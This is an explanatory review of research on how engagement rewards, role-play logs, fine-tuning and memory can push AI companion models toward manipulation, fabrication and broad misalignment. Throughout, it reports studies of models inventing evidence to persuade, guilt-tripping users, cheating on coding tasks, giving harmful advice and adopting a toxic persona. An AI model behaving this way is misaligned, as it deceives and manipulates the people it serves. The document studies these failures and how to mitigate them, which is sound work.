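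After training with the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so a model can gain approval without producing more disinformation.

El and Zou's percentage increases can also make small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% with the first method, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Even with the extra false claims, the trained model won hardly any more comparisons than before.

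Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased again with a second simulated audience, which the researchers described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. What a model learns therefore seems to depend on the audience whose approval it is trained on.

El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. Participants preferred its sales pitches to those of the original model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This supports using simulated audiences to predict what people will choose, but it doesn't show that the false claims attracted them.

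*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a small share of difficult users was enough to affect a model. The study simulated an assistant's conversations with ordinary and biased users, then trained the assistant on 20,000 of these exchanges and the users' feedback. Having 10% biased users was enough to make the assistant less honest. The main tests check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured or given an incentive to do so. The result suggests that honesty tests can detect damage that the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks missed, though the two experiments trained their models differently.

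The most recent experiment comes closest to a sustained attempt to change someone's mind. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to act as prosecutors in cases drawn from historical London trials. Over three turns, the model tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The model worked from a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it made up.

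With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training raised the larger model's average gain from 37 percentage points to 86. Fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six, and the models used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to update their belief. The smaller model used false information in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a sceptical one. Training a companion model to change the minds of users who have decided to leave might similarly reward harsher methods on those hardest to persuade.

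Wei and colleagues found that logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the models did not have to be dishonest to earn reward. But a false claim earned the same reward as a sound argument that persuaded the juror equally well. As training went on, the models also got worse at recognising fabricated claims as false, even when asked outside the courtroom role. This fits the motivated reasoning that Williams and colleagues observed, so some of the fabrications may have been errors the models could no longer detect.

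Wei and colleagues had more success with remedies. They achieved the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small number of honest examples and a penalty for dishonest or coercive tactics. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help alone. Companies could use the same combination, but guilt-tripping is harder to penalise than invented evidence because there is no fixed list to check it against. The experiment used one language model as both the juror and the main judge of the prosecutor's tactics, so it may have missed tactics that model does not recognise as dishonest.

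### Learning from what real users write

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from real users can improve a model. The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some guidance, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so the researchers concentrated on corrections. If a user asked for more detail, for example, a model rewrote the earlier reply to add it, and DPO trained the model to prefer the rewrite.

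In a second method, the model wrote 64 replies to a user's request, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of that user's preferences from past conversations. Ten people compared the trained models with the original, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They preferred the model trained with the first method 72.6% of the time and the model trained with the second 74.0% of the time.

Corrections may be a safer source of training data than approval, because a correction specifies what to change, while a thumbs-up or a quick reply shows only that something worked. Even so, Jin and colleagues found harmful feedback and contradictory requests in the data. The first method raised the score in their main test by 23.4 points with a filter based on a reward model, but by only 2.5 points without it.

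The experiment did not recreate the feedback loop that Williams and colleagues studied, because the trained model never received feedback on its own behaviour. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's replies with new ones from Llama, so the users had never seen the replies that their messages appeared to correct. The researchers tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but these tests would not show whether the model had learned to exploit particular users. Their method also gives the model a summary of each user, as the notes did in the experiment with gameable users.

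*WildReward* (2026) converts users' follow-up messages into satisfaction scores. Its labelling instructions don't treat continuing a conversation as approval, so they are stricter than a signal that counts any reply within ten minutes. If a user's reaction is unclear, the labeller can judge the assistant's answer directly and give a misleading or unsafe one the lowest score. This check would be less likely to catch gameable users' approval of a harmful reply, because that approval may be clear.

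## How does role-play in the logs leak into the default character?

Users asked for some of the coercive messages in a companion's logs. They create characters such as jealous lovers, kidnappers and vampires, and enjoy the scenes. A model trained on those scenes may learn the coercive behaviour without the request that prompted it, and could then produce it in chats where nobody wanted it.

Laboratory fine-tuning experiments give good evidence that traits can spread this way, and that keeping the right description with each training example often limits the spread. Nobody appears to have compared companion models trained on real logs with and without their descriptions. The evidence from real products concerns emojis at Meta and goblins at OpenAI.

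### One scene, stored twice

Suppose a user creates a character named Count Varro and describes him as "a vampire who keeps the heroine prisoner in his tower." Playing the heroine, she writes that she is going home. Varro answers, "The door is locked. You'll leave when I tire of you." She is delighted and writes back within a minute, so Varro's reply is logged as a success.

Supervised fine-tuning on this exchange reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives this reply. The company can store the exchange with or without Varro's description. The numbers here are invented.

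| | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the reply | Varro's description and the heroine's message | The message alone |
| Chance of such a reply before training | 50% | 1% |
| Loss | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| What training makes more likely | A vampire refusing to free his prisoner | A companion refusing to let someone go home |

When the description is included, the model is already likely to write the threat, so training changes it little, and what it learns depends partly on the description. Training changes the model more when the description is missing, because the threat is then unlikely. That change can affect any chat in which someone says they are going home, including chats with Mira, whose description doesn't mention goodbyes.

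A company could lose the description by accident if its software saves only the messages, or cuts a long chat down to its last few thousand words and drops a scene the user set up at the start. Meta keeps the character's instructions in its training text. Replika and Character.AI have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they do the same.

### Training with and without an explanation

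In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated questions. In another run, they used the same answers but began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed that instruction after training, the model almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals.

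The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues also trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model harmful in other conversations. An instruction that mentioned the flaws largely prevented this, but a similarly worded one that left them out did not. Storing Mira's description with a guilt trip would therefore probably do little good, because "warm and easygoing" doesn't explain why she would write one.

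Naming a character can be enough to limit the leak if the model has learned what that character does. The researchers taught a small Qwen model to write in capitals as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to those replies limited the spread of Spanish about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. Adding "You are Alice" was less effective against the spread of capitals. Recording only Varro's name in a log would therefore be unreliable protection, and useless if the model had never learned who Varro was.

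A persona trained without a framing instruction can start to appear by default. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, when given no instructions at test time, models that had acquired a Hitler persona this way identified as Hitler 31% of the time and gave harmful answers to other questions 11% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the first figure to 69%, while a different instruction about role-play reduced it to zero. Measured leakage can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Tan and colleagues also found that other prompts could bring back the suppressed traits fairly easily, so an explanation in the training data may confine a trait without removing it.

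### Which characters leak most

Varro is an obvious worry, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that characters who resemble the default persona pass on their habits more readily.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 versions of two small models. Each learned one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with users' wrong answers, under one of 15 prompts. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those of its default persona. Habits stayed more closely tied to their prompts when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Habits learned under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. One model trained to mention goblins under that prompt did so in 56% of its replies under the same prompt and 39% under other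 prompts.

Habits that a model learned under a particular prompt also spread further if it had first been trained with no character prompt. When both rounds of training taught the model to mention goblins, the gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. Similarly, training on one batch of logs stored without character descriptions could make habits from later batches leak more, even if the company had kept the descriptions for those. However, the experiments used fixed prompts, so the results may not apply to scenes that users build up over many messages.

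*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can adopt a character's behaviour in ordinary chats even when the training text is labelled as fiction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, each presented as the answer to a user's request for a story. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. In ordinary chats, the trained model gave harmful advice to rude users 16% of the time and never gave it to polite ones. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The result is compatible with Tan and colleagues' findings, because the requests identified the text as a story but never mentioned harmful advice or otherwise explained the character's behaviour.

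The researchers then tested which characters most influenced another model, Kimi-K2.6. In the training data, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats, the trained model adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

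Narration could also change a model's preferences. In one set of stories, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, a model trained on these stories chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories. Companion role-play often includes this kind of narration. If Mira's smile fades whenever a user reaches for his coat, a model might learn that she dislikes goodbyes even if her words are always gracious.

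Based on these results, an affectionate boyfriend character who sulks at bedtime seems more likely than Varro to influence Mira, because he is more like her. This is an inference from invented stories and artificial habits, and nobody has tested it on companion logs.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) argues that safety training makes models less convincing in roles that require cruelty or deceit, which gives developers a reason to train on villains' dialogue. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play one character. Fine-tuning lowered the average share of harmful requests the models refused from 98.5% to 74.8%. The model trained as the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5%, while the one trained as Queen Catherine refused 94%. Because each model learned only one character, the experiment can't show whether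 one character's traits leak into another. It also didn't test for guilt trips or threats.

### Long chats and recycled writing

If a company trains on every reply in its logs, people who role-play for hours supply far more of the training text than people who chat for a few minutes. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023), an early public collection of companion chats, shows how uneven the amounts can be. Volunteers used a small program to copy their conversations from Character.AI, starting in December 2022. The public version contains 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, or about a million messages. Anime, fantasy and action were the most common categories.

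The median conversation had 10 messages and the average had 40. The longest had 11,491, or about 1.1% of all the messages in the collection. If a model were trained on every message, that one chat would count for as much as about 1,150 chats of median length.

Gosling and Dale collected the chats to fine-tune Pygmalion, a family of open role-play models. They kept each character's description and greeting and, for some characters, examples of dialogue. Developers had to process these fields before training, so a developer short on time could have used the messages alone. The collection has no user ratings, so it can't show which replies people rewarded.

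A company's method of choosing conversations can also favour role-play. Meta wanted to train on conversations that its model handled badly, so it tried selecting those whose replies had the lowest average reward. Nie and colleagues report that this gave role-play and romantic prompts four times their normal share. The reward model was trained only to compare replies within a conversation, and it tended to give lower scores in longer conversations, whether or not they were harder.

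Meta now prefers to choose conversations in which the model's possible replies receive widely different scores, although Nie and colleagues still list low scores as a criterion elsewhere in their account. This is direct evidence that a real training pipeline can over-sample role-play, but Nie and colleagues report no comparison that would show whether the extra role-play changed the default persona.

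The logs also feed model-written text back into training. In PIPPA, volunteers wrote one side of each conversation and Character.AI's model wrote the other, so developers who trained on the collection were partly training on another chatbot's habits. At Meta, earlier versions of the companion model wrote many of the messages that later versions were trained on.

How far a habit grows through recycling depends on how strongly the model copies it. Let c be the share of clingy replies in the training conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that the next version's share is

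0.01 + 0.9c.

The 0.01 is the clinginess the model would show without any copying, and 0.9 is the strength of copying. Starting from 1%, the share rises to 1.9% after one round and 2.7% after two, and eventually levels off at 10%. If the strength of copying were 0.5, the share would level off at 2%. At 1 or above, the share would keep growing until something else stopped it.

In Meta's emoji experiment, emojis more than doubled even though they were hidden from the reward model, which is evidence that the model copied them from the conversation history. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers have to clean the history as well as the reward. They don't report a matching run with emoji-free histories, which would have directly tested whether the history caused the rise. But Meta also removed stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from its fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning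 prompts, and repetitive phrases became 60% less common in live chats.

However, coercion might spread much less easily than emojis, unless the reward model also favoured it. An emoji fits into almost any friendly message, and the reward model had no way to penalise it. A threat has to make sense in the conversation, and a reward model can give it a low score.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In another episode, a habit that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded in one personality spread to the rest of ChatGPT. As OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains, users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later checked, the reward meant to encourage this style gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of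 its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Some of the model's replies could also be reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for a later model, GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor.

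OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

The goblins spread even though the description was present whenever the reward applied. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' laboratory test, a goblin habit learned under a playful mentor prompt mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where it was 61.9 percentage points more common than under other prompts. Recycled text might explain the difference, or reinforcement learning might spread habits more widely than supervised fine-tuning does. When the same researchers used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model learned to cheat under a prompt for programmers, then cheated in about 54% of its answers under a prompt that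 forbade cheating.

### Keeping characters apart

Role-play can also teach a model to keep its characters separate. If each reply is paired with the character description that prompted it, the model can learn to threaten people when playing Varro and wish them goodnight when playing Mira. Meta's improvement in following character instructions fits this view.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested a simple version of this. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples in which a short cue preceded a reply with a bad trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and 500 in which the same questions had no cue and received good answers. The models showed the trait strongly with the cue and hardly at all without it. The good answers gave the models a direct contrast, which a companion company could also provide by pairing Varro's scenes with chats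 in which an easygoing character lets the user leave.

Another remedy is to mix into the training data replies that the original model gave with no character prompt. In the goblin experiment that trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 63%, so the model still learned the habit where the researchers wanted it.

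Zhao, Hu and colleagues tried something similar with ten of their role-play characters. They kept the model's replies close to the original model's on the training examples most likely to weaken its safety. On one test, the models trained this way refused 92.5% of harmful requests, compared with 76.4% after ordinary role-play training, and both versions played their characters about equally well.

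Both remedies preserve the starting model's behaviour. If earlier logs have already made that model clingy, training on its old replies will make the next version clingy too.

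## Why can training on one kind of conversation change behaviour in others?

A habit learned in one kind of conversation can spread to others, as when ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins appeared outside its Nerdy personality. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. For example, a model that learns to write unsafe code may start praising Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

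Researchers disagree about why training on one kind of conversation changes behaviour in others. One explanation is that training strengthens a bad character the model could already play. Another is that harmful behaviour spreads to whatever the model represents as similar to its training data. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a companion model trained on clingy conversations. All the evidence comes from laboratory fine-tuning rather than from training on companion logs.

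### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. In every example the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and gave no warning, although the user had not asked for flawed code.

They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity.

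Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flawed code alone therefore couldn't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate request explains the bad code without implying that the assistant is malicious. Anthropic's comparison with a child playing a bully in a school play is based on the same idea.

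*Conditional misalignment* repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, which again gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when the questions included classroom wording like that in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were harmful. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

### A toxic character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's activations. They first showed that the training data did not have to be code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or any of the other subjects they tested, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

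Unlike the method for computing a persona vector, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a trait first. It is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N.

Here h is the model's activation at one word or part of a word, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that direction. OpenAI's dictionary had 2.1 million directions, but only 64 could have a non-zero strength at once, which is why the method is called sparse. Because so few can be active, many directions come to match something recognisable. When Mira says goodnight, a direction for farewells might have strength 3 and one for affection strength 2, while nearly all the others have strength zero. Researchers work out what a direction (also called a feature) represents by reading the texts that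 activate it most.

Wang and colleagues ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then added each of the top 1,000 to GPT-4o's activations to see whether the answers became harmful. Ten features stood out. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to free a chatbot from its rules by giving it a persona. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

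Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss when the model is trained on examples of bad advice. But the character also has opinions about money, power and human beings, and strengthening it makes the model more likely to express those too.

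*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakened features for empathetic language and for responding to a crisis. If training on companion logs did the same, the risk to users in distress would be especially worrying.

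Emergent misalignment can also come from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. In its written reasoning, a version without safety training sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona. An engagement reward isn't designed to favour wrong answers, but *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which rewards with no harmful content also caused emergent misalignment.

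### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues kept their training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong for health advice, while for code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature had already strengthened at 5%, when the model's answers to the test questions still showed no harm.

On those questions, further training on about 200 examples of secure code removed the misalignment almost completely. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviour did not fully return to its original level.

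Adding good data to the training mix can also hide the problem from standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but this rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. A company that mixed pleasant conversations with Mira's guilt trips in its training data might likewise get a model that passes standard tests but still guilt-trips people at bedtime.

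Making the model well behaved beforehand may not help much either. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) found that models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. These models started out safer than those without the extra text, but their harmful answers ended up just as extreme.

### Does human writing have the same effect?

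Language models wrote most of these training sets. Wang and colleagues also trained models on human mistakes, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong answers to maths questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when it had also become incoherent, and fewer than 1% of answers from models that stayed coherent were misaligned. Flawed human data did slightly more damage than good human data, but not consistently, and neither activated the toxic persona feature much.

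A version of GPT-4o without safety training was more fragile. Already, 7% of its answers were misaligned, and training it on harmless human writing made this worse, mostly in the same few areas.

Vetter and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

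In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got a different result. They trained Qwen models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The models and scoring differed from OpenAI's, and one of the scores could fall just because an answer was incoherent. It remains unclear how much harm training on ordinary human writing can do.

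A model wrote most of the replies in companion logs, so the logs look more like the synthetic data that reliably causes emergent misalignment. This is an inference, and the similarity matters only if enough of the replies are harmful.

### Harm that follows similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of harm is ordinary generalisation and that talk of an evil persona explains little. They ran the training prompts through each model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations to find a centre, c. For any new prompt with activation h, they then calculated

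distance = 1 − (h · c) / (|h| |c|).

The fraction measures how closely the two arrows point the same way. If the centre is at (4, 3) on graph paper, a prompt at (3, 4) points in nearly the same direction, so its distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. A prompt at (−3, 4) is at a right angle to the centre, so its distance is 1.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They tested each fine-tuned model on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more harmful the reply tended to be. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

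This is strong evidence that harm spreads unevenly and that where it spreads is partly predictable, but it is weaker evidence about any single reply. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported each model's best-performing layer, which makes the pattern look clearer. Adding random text to a prompt could also change how harmful the reply was, and distance hardly predicted those changes.

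The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as chatty advice. They did the same with a set of odd aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment. On average, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment than the conversational versions. The test questions were also conversational, so the code versions resembled them less.

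They also looked for a single direction that represented misalignment in every model. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

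Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models that had only been told to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between harm and distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the evil instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. However, the correlations for the instructed models varied widely, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

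### Learning too well, or forgetting

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied the training process and found that, in most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They tried several training schedules with bad financial advice, hoping to find a model that learned the advice without the wider harm. On the largest sets of test questions, when one run learned the advice better than another, its safety score was never more than about four points higher on a 100-point scale.

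They also considered whether forgetting could be the cause. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, including its safety training, and old habits from pretraining may then return. If forgetting were the only cause, a misaligned model should answer badly on the same questions as the original pretrained model. On the larger question sets, the average correlation between the two models' safety scores was 0.30. Forgetting may therefore contribute, but the correlation may also arise because some questions are likely to get bad answers from any model.

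Other results from the same study support the similarity explanation. Fine-tuning changed the model's activations on test prompts in much the same direction as on training prompts. The changes were more similar for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, at least at the last token of each prompt.

### Can both explanations be right?

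The findings may disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. OpenAI found the same toxic persona feature active in models trained on code and on advice, whereas Li and colleagues found that the overall directions for code and advice had little in common. An overall direction combines everything that changed. Suppose training on code shifts a model by (1, 3) and training on advice shifts it by (1, −3), where the first number is toxicity and the second is writing style. The cosine between the two shifts is −0.8, even though both increase toxicity by the same amount.

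Nobody appears to have applied both methods to the same models, so this is only a possible reconciliation. Vetter and colleagues' results partly support each side. Weakening some features repaired models trained on medical, legal or security advice, but weakening the features that were best at causing harm in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not repair those models across all three subjects.

The comparison with evil instructions rules out a simple version of the persona explanation, in which training makes the model equally evil in every setting, but it doesn't rule out a character that appears mainly in some settings. Su and colleagues tied learned traits to a short cue, which shows that a learned character can depend on context.

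Role-play also differs from emergent misalignment inside the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Its scores ran from 0 for a typical falsehood to 1 for a typical truth. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 to play historical figures raised the scores of falsehoods those figures believed by 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The two increases aren't strictly comparable because the statements were different, but they suggest that a model can learn to play a character such as Count Varro without the deeper change that training on bad advice seems to cause.

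The two explanations might answer different questions. A strengthened character would explain why training a model on bad code leads it to talk about enslaving people, which similarity alone does not explain. That talk also comes up more in some conversations than in others, and similarity would explain why. Domingues and colleagues, who introduce a benchmark for emergent misalignment, point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against each other.

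### What this could mean for companion models

Suppose a company trains its model on thousands of intimate late-night chats in which the companion sulks, flatters and makes people feel guilty about leaving. The two explanations predict different behaviour from the model afterwards.

| What a user writes | If training strengthened a clingy character | If harm follows similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight, I'm off to bed" | A guilt trip | A guilt trip |
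| "She left me and I can't stop crying" | Encouragement to rely on the companion alone | Much the same |
| "Is there a running club near me?" | Advice against going, because other people will be there | An ordinary answer, unless the chat has been intimate |
| "Which form do I need for my tax return?" | Flattery, or a needy remark at the end | An ordinary answer |

These predictions are inferences from experiments in which the bad advice was dangerous or plainly wrong. A guilt trip is milder, so a model that learns to be clingy might pick up the rest of a jealous partner's character without becoming malicious.

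Several results suggest that traits trained in one subject spread widely to others, especially flattery. Su and colleagues trained models on sycophantic, evil or fact-inventing replies in one subject, such as health. The traits also appeared in career advice and car maintenance, where sycophancy and invention were stronger than evil. By their measure, replies with an evil character also caused far more misalignment than advice that was merely wrong. This is relevant to companion logs, which are full of replies with a strong character.

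Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such traits travel. They trained five models on one subject, tested them on others, and found that the rates in any two subjects were related by

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers α and β depend on the trait and the two subjects. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe advice in 84% of its medical answers would also give it in about half of its DIY answers.

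Sycophancy spread at close to a one-to-one rate, so a model that flattered people in 60% of its legal answers would also flatter them in about 60% of its financial answers. Unsafe advice usually spread less. Common training adjustments, such as a lower learning rate, reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. Training only the model's last few layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but did not affect the spread of sycophancy.

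All these subjects involved someone asking for advice, so the model's activations for them were probably similar. Activations for a tearful conversation and a tax question could differ more. The results make it plausible that flattery learned in the first would carry over to the second, but they don't show that it would.

The experiment most like training on a companion log is in *Conditional misalignment*, which trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions, but it gave some when the questions were set at sea. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of replies were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

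A companion's logs may have the same structure, with coercive replies clustered around goodbyes and break-ups and harmless ones elsewhere. If so, the harm would probably be concentrated in intimate or distressed chats, and a test of practical questions would miss it. The harm could still be worse than anything in the logs. The fishing-trip answers went beyond bad recipes, which were the only harmful content in the training data.

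Training could also affect every character on the app. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. When the researchers asked misaligned models to answer questionnaires as various people, the answers moved towards the extremes. Similar damage to a companion model might make Mira and the strict piano teacher harder to tell apart.

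A company could test these predictions by training one copy of a model on its real logs and another on the same conversations with the coercive replies rewritten as easygoing ones. Beforehand, it would measure how similar each test question was to the logs, and include practical questions in both an intimate and a businesslike style. If the first copy also behaved worse than the second on businesslike questions unlike the logs, that would suggest training had strengthened a character. If the difference between the copies shrank steadily as questions became less like the logs, similarity would be the better predictor of behaviour. No published study appears to have run this test on real companion logs.

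## Can memory and long conversations shift a persona without retraining?

Memory and long conversations can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Controlled studies show that stored memories can make general-purpose assistants more sycophantic, sometimes much more. Long emotional conversations also move models away from their default persona, though much of that movement seems to follow changes in what the user writes. Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, and nobody appears to have tracked clinginess through the memory of a real companion app.

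### From a remark to a stored trait

A memory feature works in a loop. After a chat, a language model writes a summary of the conversation or a short list of facts from it, which the software stores. When the user returns, the software adds some or all of these entries to the model's input before the model writes its next reply. The next summary then covers that reply too.

Here is an invented example. Mira's description calls her warm and easygoing throughout, and nobody retrains the model.

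| Session | What happens | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user mentions dinner with his friend Priya. Mira jokes, "Should I be jealous?" and he laughs. | "Mira was jealous of Priya." |
| 2 | He mentions Priya again. Mira asks whether Priya is more fun to talk to. | "Mira gets jealous when the user sees Priya." |
| 3 | He is off to a football match with colleagues. Mira complains that everyone gets his time except her, and he tells her not to be silly. | "Mira feels left out when the user sees other people." |
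| 4 | He says goodnight early. Mira asks who else he is talking to. | "Mira is possessive and needs reassurance." |
| 5 | He says hello. Mira asks where he has been, and with whom. | "Mira and the user often argue about his friends." |

The first summary leaves out that Mira was joking, and the third leaves out the user's objection. The fourth describes a few episodes as a trait. By the fifth session, the model has one old line calling Mira easygoing and four newer ones that suggest otherwise.

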